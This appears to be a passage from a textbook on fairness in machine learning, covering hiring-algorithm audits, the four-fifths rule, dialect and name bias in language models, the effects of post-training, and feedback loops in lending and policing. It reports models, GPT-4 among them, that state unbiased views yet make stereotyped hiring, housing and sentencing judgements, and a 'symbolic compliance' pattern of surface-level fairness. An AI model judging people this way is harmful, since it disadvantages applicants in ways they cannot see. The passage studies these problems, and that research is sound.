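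Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as altruism, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model on game results, using at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role as positive examples and random profiles from the pymetrics database as negative examples. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anyone above 0.5 as recommended. About 42% of applications fell below that threshold. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so recruiters were unlikely to look at those the model had not recommended.

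Unlike the labels in earlier examples, this one records who already works for the employer rather than how well anyone works. A high score means that someone plays more like current staff than like other people. If an employer had hired few Black people, and any measure from the games differed on average between Black and white players, the model could learn to give higher scores to the style of play more common among white players, even though neither the games nor the scores included race.

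The company knew of this risk and tried to remove bias from each model. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. But such a constraint applies to the people in the developer's data, and the model may still treat later applicants unevenly. Bommasani and colleagues did not have access to the development process, so they could not establish whether this is why disparities appeared.

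### The four-fifths rule

In US employment practice, a selection procedure has an *adverse impact* on a group if the group's selection rate is below four fifths of the most-selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. The significance test divides the difference between the two selection rates by the amount of variation that chance would produce:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

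Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *s* is the rate for both groups together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants. The difference counts as significant if *z*, ignoring its sign, is at least 1.96. Suppose a model recommends 21 of 30 white applicants and 15 of 30 Black applicants. The ratio of the rates is 0.71, which is below 0.8, but *z* is 1.6, so there is no adverse impact. If each group had 300 applicants and the rates stayed the same, *z* would be 5.0 and there would be adverse impact.

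The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which may not last much longer. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the disparate-impact provisions of federal employment law are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets them. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that former EEOC leaders dispute this. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines in November 2026, according to the National Law Review, but Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) notes that liability for disparate impact would survive them. The ratio describes a difference in outcomes whatever its legal status.

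Pymetrics researchers had earlier combined applications to all positions and found no adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they combined the applications, but found some adverse impact when they tested each position separately.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
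| Positions tested separately | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

They tested a position only if at least 30 applicants from the group had reported their race. Because hundreds of tests will produce some significant results by chance, they applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among those results to 5%. Without it, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would have been 136 instead of 82. Had the models recommended Black applicants to those 82 positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward. The disparities varied by occupation, affecting 17% of the computing and mathematical positions tested for Black applicants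 but only 3% of the sales positions.

### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the study, explains the discrepancy with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With some invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Ratio of Black to white rate |
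|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 560 of 800 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.17 |
| Finance jobs | 60 of 200 (30%) | 360 of 600 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1.03 |

A Black applicant for a finance job has half a white applicant's chance of being recommended, and it does not help her that other people get warehouse work. The recommendation system would still pass an audit that checks only the ratio pooled across all jobs.

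Pooling applicants across positions can also produce a disparity that no single position has. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants choose between two jobs, one that accepts 20% of applicants from each group and one that accepts 80%. If 800 of the Black applicants choose the first job and 800 of the white applicants choose the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 32% for Black applicants and 68% for white applicants. Testing each position separately measures only how a model treats people who want the same job, while pooling also reflects which jobs people apply for.

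The arithmetic is correct either way, so the choice of unit depends on what the measurement is for. Bommasani and colleagues argue that adverse impact is about individual jobs, because the guidelines exist to detect discrimination by a single employer. That is a good legal reason to measure each job separately, and the interests of applicants also support it. But a small unit may include only a few dozen people, and a test on so few will miss all but the largest differences. New York City's guidance for auditors of hiring algorithms appears to favour pooling.

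Someone also has to choose which groups to compare. When the researchers divided applicants by both race and sex, 8.5% of the positions tested had an adverse impact on Black women, but those positions received 44% of Black women's applications. An auditor who looked only at sex would have found adverse impact on women in fewer than 2% of positions.

### Adverse impact and discrimination

An employer could accept all these numbers and still deny having discriminated. Under US law, adverse impact can start an investigation, but the employer may show that its procedure is related to the job. The dispute may then be over whether a less discriminatory procedure would have worked as well. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether such an alternative existed. Their results show that a procedure can affect groups differently even when it doesn't use group labels. Whether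 these effects are unjust depends partly on what the games measure.

The researchers had no data on job performance, so they do not know whether the people the models rejected would have done well. This gap weakens the defence of the models as much as the criticism. To justify the disparity, an employer would need evidence that high scorers do better work. An applicant's resemblance to 50 current employees does not show this, because the employer may never have hired anyone different. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

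Human recruiters might do worse. The largest experiment on American employers, by Patrick Kline and colleagues, sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 big companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. This figure is not directly comparable to the 10.6% for pymetrics. Kline's applicants were equally qualified by design, so a difference in callbacks was evidence of unequal treatment, whereas real applicants may differ in ways that matter for the job. Nobody had recruiters assess the 3.4 million people who played the pymetrics games. Some earlier studies found that employers hired better or less conventional candidates when recruiters followed an algorithm's advice, while others found that the combination discriminated more than people did alone. The pymetrics study therefore does not show that an employer should go back to reading résumés by hand.

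The most serious weakness in the data is that about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their counts to be too low as a result, because 974 of the 1,746 positions had too few Black applicants on record to test. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, since people who report their race may differ from those who do not. The applicants also came from many countries, including India and the United Kingdom, so some racial gaps could partly reflect differences between countries. An employer that collected no information on race could not detect any racial disparity.

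### Rejected everywhere

The researchers were also concerned about *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. If employers decide independently, an applicant rejected by one still has a fair chance with the next. The probability of being rejected everywhere is then the product of the positions' rejection rates. At the average rejection rate of about 42%, roughly 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. In the pymetrics data, the models rejected 10% of such applicants from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance at the same average rate, although only 522 people applied that many times. The researchers' own baseline used each position's actual selection rate, and for every number of applications, rejection from all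 positions was more common than this baseline predicted.

Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and in 42 cases different employers used the same model. A second application was therefore often judged on the same results as the first.

Bommasani and colleagues compared this with Kline's experiment, where rejections from every employer were about as common as chance predicts. They suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because Kline's team deliberately made its fictitious applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in suitability, so competent employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates even without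 communicating. This could explain some of the excess in the pymetrics data.

A simulation suggests that few people, if any, were unsuitable for everything. The researchers had pymetrics score about 940 randomly chosen applicants with 495 models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of the models. But people do not apply to 495 employers, so the researchers also limited each person to positions linked, through shared applicants, to the ones they had actually chosen. It then took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

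Employers that switch to language models may not escape the problem by buying from different companies. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, September 2026) compared ten models from ten developers. Each model repeatedly chose which of two applicants to call for an interview, across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name to indicate race and gender, and the graduation year to indicate age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. If each model's preference were a coin flip, about 1% of these applicants would be excluded. The models excluded 5.6% before post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, and 17.3% after it.

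The pattern of disadvantage differed from that at pymetrics. The language models tended to favour Black applicants and women, and the gap between groups came mainly from age. After post-training, they excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Deleting dates of birth would not have prevented this, because graduation year was the only indication of age. The two studies' rates are not comparable, because one records real screening decisions and the other uses artificial choices between two short profiles, one of which must always be rejected.

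Most of the models' increased agreement was unrelated to race, gender or age. Bone and colleagues attribute it largely to better judgement of qualifications, since skills, job titles and degrees explained more of the models' choices after post-training. This agreement is good for employers and hard to object to when the rejected applicants can't do the job, but it is a problem when the screeners are wrong. Suppose three employers each use a screener that wrongly rejects 20% of capable applicants. If the screeners err independently, fewer than 1% of capable applicants are rejected by all three, but if the employers share one screener, 20% are. Each employer would measure the same error rate in both cases, so none of them could detect the difference from its own records.

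## Associations learned from text, and what later training does to them

A language model that screens résumés has learned which names, hobbies and phrases go with which people before anyone gives it a job application. It learns this in *pre-training*, a long first stage that adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next word well across a very large body of text. The label is the word the writer used, and the usual loss is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave that word.

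Suppose the text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that", and the next word is "she" in 900 of them and "he" in the other 100. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" the rest, its average loss is

−0.9 × ln(*q*) − 0.1 × ln(1 − *q*)

This is 0.69 if the model treats the two words as equally likely and reaches its minimum of 0.33 at *q* = 0.9. Training therefore pushes the model towards 90%, the actual proportion in the 1,000 sentences. That proportion becomes an assumption about a person when someone asks for a reference for a nurse called Alex and the model writes "she".

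Associations can also form without any sentence that states them. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of "cause", a neutral word that acquires a negative association because it often appears near "damage", "chaos" and "illness". They suggest that the same process explains much of what psychologists call implicit bias in people. Someone who keeps seeing or hearing a group mentioned with an unflattering word will link the two, whatever they believe about the group.

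### Measuring associations between words

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan published the best-known early test of such associations in 2017. They studied *word embeddings*, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures their similarity, with 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Let *A* be a set of pleasant words and *B* a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a word *w* is

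*s*(*w*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

To compare two sets of names, *X* and *Y*, the researchers calculated

*d* = [average of *s* over *X* − average of *s* over *Y*] / standard deviation of *s* over all the names

If the names in *X* have an average association of 0.06, those in *Y* have −0.02, and the standard deviation is 0.05, then *d* is 1.6, a very large difference. The design is based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories.

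In embeddings trained on web text, flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans. The strength of an occupation's association with female words closely tracked the share of its workers who were women. The same process produced a harmless association, a prejudiced one and a fairly accurate one, and the loss function does not distinguish between them.

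### Judging a writer by dialect

Dialect is a less obvious signal of race than a name. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models respond to African American English. The researchers adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave a model either "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" or the same sentence with "I am", and compared how strongly it associated each writer with adjectives such as "intelligent". No prompt mentioned race. The results were similar whether the paired texts had the same meaning or, in a version closer to real life, differed in content too.

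Researchers tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and compared the models' adjectives for writers of African American English with those that Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys between 1933 and 2012. The models' adjectives agreed most with the 1933 survey and hardly at all with the 2012 survey. When the prompt asked about African Americans directly, however, the adjectives were much more favourable. In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human feedback, all the strong associations with the group's name were positive, while all those with its dialect were negative.

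The associations affected simulated decisions. The models linked writers of African American English less strongly with occupations in general. The links were weakest for jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and strongest for jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict defendants who used the dialect, and more likely to choose the death penalty for those who had committed murder.

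To check whether the models mark down any departure from standard English, Hofmann and colleagues tried Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text. They concluded that neither a bias against dialects in general nor a bias against errors could explain the results. The study is weaker on realism, because no court sentences people on the basis of one statement and a language model. The experiment is good evidence that the association exists and can influence an output, but it does not measure how much harm follows in practice.

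### Dialect and accent in newer models

The effect has persisted beyond the models of 2024. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji won a best paper award at an AI ethics conference in October 2026 for a study of ten *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. Abdullah told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that they tested the models on housing because telephone experiments had shown landlords offering fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each with one meaning in four varieties of English, and had the models assess each writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate. Earlier comparisons of standard American and African American English could not separate race from prestige, so Abdullah and Orji added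 Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Across more than half a million scores, they found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. The scores measure the probabilities of words such as "reliable" and "shady", and a landlord reading a model's final answer would not see those probabilities.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that models perform worse on texts in dialects than on matched texts in standard English, even though they recognise the two as equivalent in meaning. Misunderstanding therefore does not seem to be the cause. The gap grows at every stage, beginning with *tokenization*, the step that cuts text into the pieces a model processes. Changing a single stage reduced particular disparities but did not close the underlying gap.

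With speech, whether a study finds accent bias depends heavily on how it compares the answers. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), models gave advice in response to speech in different accents. When each answer was scored separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, accent made no significant difference across 2,880 scores. In head-to-head comparisons, however, answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of the time and lost to those for every other accent. The models were about equally polite to everyone, with 88% of respectfulness comparisons tied, so these speakers would have had little reason to suspect that they were getting worse advice. *VIBE* (2026) also found the largest accent effects in advice and the smallest in reviews of job candidates, and this pattern held in a second collection of recordings from 24 speakers.

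A five-point scale can hide small differences. If one answer deserves 3.1 and another 2.9, both get a 3, but a direct comparison always favours the first. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested this by having models rate pairs of tweets in standard and African American English for 12 traits, either separately or together, and found stronger bias when the tweets were rated together. Comparison may reveal an existing preference as well as strengthen one, but the distinction matters little to an applicant, since employers and landlords usually have to choose between people.

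### Models that pass tests for bias

The gap between direct and indirect questions is not specific to dialect. In Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, GPT-4 did very well on standard tests. Given questions that lacked the information to answer them, such as which of two people had done something wrong, it correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. The researchers then gave eight models a list of words and told them to write one of two group names beside each. The score, as Apsel and Jones describe it, is

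score = share of one list paired with the stereotyped group + share of the other list paired with the other group − 1

A model that pairs every career word with "Ben" and every family word with "Julia" scores 1, and a model with no tendency either way scores about 0. In one example, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which scores 1. Across the eight models, bias was significant for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

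The test exaggerates bias in some ways. A model that gives "black" a slightly higher probability than "white" for each unpleasant word, and always outputs the more probable word, scores the same as one that gives "black" a much higher probability. The words also name colours, which have old associations of their own, so a model may have learned to link "black" with "tragic" partly from sentences about moods and funerals.

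The accompanying decision test is harder to dismiss. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. It also tended to have Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia lead one on weddings, even though it overwhelmingly rejected the statement that women are bad at managing people. These biases were weaker than those in the word lists, and the models refused to answer about a fifth of the decision prompts.

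### How post-training changes the associations

All eight of those models had been through post-training. In a common form of it, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from their choices to give each answer a reward. The computer then adjusts the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving far from what it learned in pre-training. In the ideal solution, for any given prompt,

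new odds of answer 1 over answer 2 = old odds × e^((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/β)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rewards and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the odds of "she" over "he" for the nurse are 9 to 1. If the raters like both answers equally, the odds stay at 9 to 1. To make them even, the reward for "he" has to be higher by about 2.2 × β. Nothing about the text determines whether the raters should prefer "he", so the people who write their instructions have to decide which associations to keep.

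The formula may also explain why a model can output praise for a group and still treat its dialect badly. Raters are likely to notice and penalise an insult to Black people, but they are much less likely to compare how a model describes two strangers who write differently. If the rewards do not differ, the relative odds of those descriptions stay as they were before this training. Real training departs from the formula because what a network learns from one prompt also affects its responses to others, sometimes further than its developers intended.

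Tristan Botelho and Qingyang Wang of Yale call a related pattern "symbolic compliance" in *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*. They had GPT evaluate identical start-up pitches under different founders' names, for a total of 26,000 evaluations. According to 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese press report *AI評估表面公正實則不公平 研究揭露大型語言模型潛藏偏見*, the experiment used 2,000 pitches and names that suggested white or Black men and women. GPT gave slightly higher scores to white women, Black men and Black women and ranked them last less often, but they were no more likely to win.

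Because the pitches were identical, equal treatment would give every group the same chance of winning, so it was not a fault that the model didn't raise the chances of women and Black men. Oddly, though, it tended not to rank them last, which improves their average position without ever getting them funded.

Botelho and Wang's second experiment supports their interpretation better. GPT evaluated the pitches again after seeing a simulated human evaluation. It corrected low scores more readily when the human had openly cited a stereotype than when the same bias was expressed as a business criticism, and even then the corrections were limited. A human colleague might also miss the disguised bias, since doubts about market size are often sincere. But prejudice in real organisations more often sounds like a business doubt than an insult, so a safeguard that detects only insults will miss most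 of it.

### Whether reasoning reduces the bias

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call *reasoning*. Apsel and Jones repeated the word-list test with and without it, using 15 stereotypes and 50 runs for each. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
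| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced stereotyped associations in two model families and made no significant difference in the others. The Claude result is more convincing because the researchers changed only a setting, whereas the other comparison was between two different models, o3 and GPT-4.1. The largest reductions were in well-known stereotypes, such as those about race and guilt or women and careers. Associations with skin tone and body weight barely changed, perhaps because words like "dark" and "thin" have many other uses.

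A second experiment used neutral words that often appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning produced no similar reduction for these words, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. A plausible explanation is that the written steps make a stereotype recognisable, and some models have learned in post-training to avoid stereotypes they recognise.

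Asking models for reasons has worked less well in hiring. The Singapore résumé study found no reliable improvement. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, found none either. There, requiring an explanation mainly made the models less likely to hire anyone.

### Why name audits point in different directions

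In a *correspondence experiment*, researchers submit the same application under different names. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to language models and found moderate disparities by race and gender. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the research, 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated women and people of colour higher than white men with identical materials, typically by a few percentage points. The pattern held when the researchers changed the prompt and when they removed interview transcripts.

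Audits disagree partly because they tested models of different ages. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications to real American job postings. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" to only the white applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. Kline's experiment on human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. The table shows some of the gaps, in percentage points.

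| Model | White rate minus Black rate | Male rate minus female rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The gaps for GPT-5.4-mini are too small to distinguish from zero. Gao and colleagues turned off its reasoning, so the model might behave differently in ordinary use.

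The bias a test finds can depend on the question asked as well as the model. Gerszberg and colleagues found that when the prompt asked whether to hire an applicant, women were 14% more likely to get a "yes" than men with the same résumé, and they usually got higher ratings too. But most of the models recommended paying women less, by under three cents on the dollar overall. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026) describes a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 responses in which the salary advice given to the same candidate differed greatly depending on gender. *Understanding LLM behavior in regulated financial tasks*, by Bowen, Price and colleagues, reports a mortgage experiment in which Black applicants faced interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher, the equivalent of losing 30 points of credit score. A developer that had tested only whether its model said "yes" to Black job applicants would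 have missed this.

An average across occupations can also hide opposite effects. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports on an experiment in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. When the résumés were later screened, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones.

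These findings are compatible because whether a model is biased against women depends on its version, the cue, the task and whether applicants compete directly. An employer therefore learns little from an audit of another model on another task.

### Does a model just hold up a mirror?

Defenders of neutrality often say that a language model merely reflects society, so anyone who dislikes its output should change society. This is the facts claim applied to text, and they are right that engineers did not invent the stereotypes. A model can learn from text to treat nurses as women even if nobody at the company that built it believes that they are.

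But a model reflects the texts it learns from, and somebody selects them. Suppose 5% of the doctors in a collection of old novels are women, compared with 40% in a collection of recent news. A model that learns equally from both will put the share at 22.5%. If the developer gives the news nine times as much weight, the estimate rises to 36.5%. Both figures accurately summarize a body of text, and neither has to match the share of women among real doctors. Developers choose such weights mostly to make models more capable, which may be an epistemic reason, but the choice still determines whose descriptions of doctors count for more. A reflection can also be far out of date. In the dialect results, the models' adjectives resembled the attitudes of 1933 more than those of 2012. Hofmann and colleagues do think the contrast between the models' polite statements and hostile associations resembles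 society, because many Americans avoid open racism while keeping negative beliefs, and a defender could fairly claim that as a reflection too.

Models can also exaggerate what they learn. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" in 90% of the training text, a program that always outputs the most probable word will write "she" every time. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024) compared human-written biographies and reviews of professors with texts written by three models, checking whether the language portrayed someone as a leader or a helper. The gender gap was larger in the models' texts. Bai and colleagues similarly note that people associate "black" with negative words, but less uniformly than GPT-4 did. Models may even form biases that no text contained, based on their own past decisions.

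Comparing a model to a mirror also overlooks that people often describe a bias in order to criticise it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave GPT-4o and a Qwen model scientific accounts of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The accounts called it a bias, yet the models' choices showed more loss aversion when the accounts reported more of it. If stereotypes work the same way, training on an article that documents prejudice could make a model more prejudiced. This is uncertain because the experiment concerned money and put the accounts in the prompt, where they may affect a model differently from training text.

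### Is the correction what introduces values?

Critics of post-training make the opposite complaint, that pre-training recorded how people write and values entered when companies began adjusting the results. The audits give this view some support. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training probably explain why later models stopped favouring white men and often began to favour other applicants. Knowledge at Wharton also raises the possibility of overcorrection.

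The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Gao and colleagues included only one model from 2023, and later models differ from it in size and training text as well as in post-training. GPT-3.5 had also been trained on human feedback, so its preference for white names does not show what an uncorrected model would do. Comparing the same model before and after post-training is a better test. When Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona did this with ten models, the main change was greater agreement between models on skills and degrees.

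The critics are nevertheless right that post-training involves non-epistemic values, since raters who prefer a respectful answer are not predicting text. But that doesn't make a model neutral before it is corrected. An accurate prediction about text can still be a poor guide to who can do a job, and an employer that uses it for hiring has chosen to treat it as a measure of ability. Correction can also improve accuracy. If two résumés are identical except for the names, and the names carry no further information about ability, a model that scores them differently is wrong about at least one applicant.

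Equal scores are only one possible aim. Gao and colleagues consider a preference for Black applicants as unfair as a preference for white ones, because a screener should treat identical applicants identically. Others might defend a small preference as compensation for discrimination elsewhere, or argue that an applicant who earned the same degree against greater obstacles is likely to be more able. The argument about ability is partly factual, but those about identical treatment and compensation concern what employers owe to applicants, and more training text would not settle them. A developer that adopts one of these aims in post-training chooses it for every employer that uses the model, and an employer that disagrees may find out only by running its own audit.

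## Predictions that change the data a model learns from

Many machine learning systems partly produce the data they later learn from, through a process called a *feedback loop*. For example, once a lender acts on a model's predictions, its next set of records contains only the loans the model approved, at interest rates based on the model's scores. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on such effects. In some loops, decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded, and in others they change the outcomes themselves.

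### Outcomes that nobody records

A lender can find out whether someone would repay a loan only by lending to them, and a court can find out whether a defendant would reoffend on release only by releasing them. Such records have *selective labels*, meaning they contain outcomes only for the people the decision-maker selected.

A lender that stops lending where defaults look too common can't find out if it has overestimated the risk there. Suppose it makes ten loans in each of 100 towns, and the true default rate is 10% everywhere. It then stops lending in any town where at least three of the ten borrowers defaulted. By chance, this will happen in about seven towns. The lender collects no more data there, so its estimate for those towns stays at 30% or more. In about 35 other towns nobody defaults, so the lender underestimates the risk. But it keeps lending in those towns, sees some defaults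 and corrects its estimate.

Testing the model on loans set aside for checking would not reveal the problem, because none of the new loans come from the seven towns. To detect it, the lender would have to make some loans that its model would reject. A defender of the value-free ideal could rightly call this good statistics, but a bail court that wanted the same information would have to release some defendants it considers dangerous. The public would bear the risk, and the data cannot determine how much risk is worth taking to get better data.

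### Predictions that change the outcome

Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk, which makes the loan harder to repay. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues named this phenomenon *performative prediction* in 2020. Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results when an institution uses a model with weights θ. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

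PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* from *D*(θ)

A model is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that its own use would produce.

Suppose 25% of a certain type of borrower default at the ordinary interest rate and 45% default at a high rate. Suppose also that the bank charges the high rate when the predicted risk is above 20%. A model trained on old loans at the ordinary rate predicts 25%, so the bank charges the high rate and 45% of the borrowers default. The retrained model then predicts 45%. That prediction is exactly right and further retraining won't change it, so the model is stable.

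A model that predicted 20% would keep borrowers on the ordinary rate, and 25% of them would default. Its prediction would be slightly too low, but its average squared error would be 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the stable model. It is the optimal model in this example. But retraining on the new data would raise the prediction to 25%, and the bank would go back to charging the high rate.

"Optimal" means only that the model minimizes the loss. If 40% of the borrowers defaulted at the ordinary rate and 95% at the high rate, the optimal model would predict 95%, because an almost certain outcome is easy to predict. Its error would be very low, but nearly all the borrowers would default.

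This is a harder problem for the epistemic claim than inaccurate records are. Suppose 10% of borrowers default at the ordinary interest rate and 30% at the high rate. If the prediction determines which rate they are charged, predictions of 10% and 30% would both come true, so both are perfectly calibrated. The 10% prediction has a lower squared error, but only because rarer defaults are easier to predict. The obvious reason to prefer it is that fewer people default, which is a reason based on people's welfare.

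Philosophers disagree about how far modellers should follow such reasons. Fybish and Susnjak describe Donal Khosrowi's contrast between an "appraisal" view, on which performative effects can be good, and a "mitigation" view, on which modellers should try to counteract them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape models in ways that undermine their credibility, and mitigation may forgo real benefits.

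### Two districts with equal crime

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. It learns from police records, which depend partly on where police have already been. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this process with an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each district. Each day the department draws a ball, sends its patrol to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

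Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the records start with six crimes in A and four in B. Each day, one patrol goes to A or B with a probability equal to that district's share of the records, and it always finds one crime. On the first day, the patrol has a 60% chance of going to A. If it does, A will have seven of the eleven records and a 64% chance of the next patrol. If the patrol goes to B, A's chance falls to 55%. Weighted by their probabilities, these two chances still average 60%.

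A's expected share of patrols therefore never moves towards the correct 50%, however much data the department collects. The actual share drifts at first and then settles, because each new record changes it less as the total grows. A has about a 27% chance of ending up with more than 70% of the patrols, and about a 20% chance of ending up with between 45% and 55%.

If the department instead sent every patrol to the district with the longer record, A would get all of them. After 100 days, the records would show 106 crimes in A and four in B, and anyone who looked only at the records would think the policy was working.

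Feedback also exaggerates real differences in crime. Suppose A has 25% more crime than B, so A would get 56% of patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime. Ensign and colleagues proved that A's share in the urn instead tends towards 100%. Patrols in A find more crime, which brings more patrols to A, so the department counts the same difference repeatedly.

Their correction discards some of the crimes that patrols find, and a larger share of them where patrols go more often. The department keeps a crime found in A with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and a crime found in B with a probability equal to A's share. At the start, A gets 60% of patrols and the department keeps 40% of what they find, which adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 records a day on average. B gets 40% of patrols and the department keeps 60%, which also adds 0.24. New records arrive at the same rate from both districts,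 so the initial difference of two records gradually stops mattering.

| How the department uses its records | A's long-run share, equal crime | A's long-run share, 25% more crime in A |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols in proportion to records | Unpredictable, 60% on average | Approaches 100% |
| All patrols to the district with the longer record | 100% | 100% |
| Patrols in proportion to corrected records | 50% | 56% |

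The correction works only if patrols sometimes visit both districts. If they all go to A, the department makes no discoveries in B and learns nothing about crime there. Even an accurate crime rate doesn't determine where patrols should go. A department might reasonably send more of them where they prevent the most harm, or fewer where residents suffer most from being stopped.

The urn example is also evidence against the tool claim that whether a model does good or harm depends entirely on how people use it. Nobody in the example wants to watch A more closely, but the design still gives us reason to expect unequal policing.

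### A simulation of Oakland and a trial in Los Angeles

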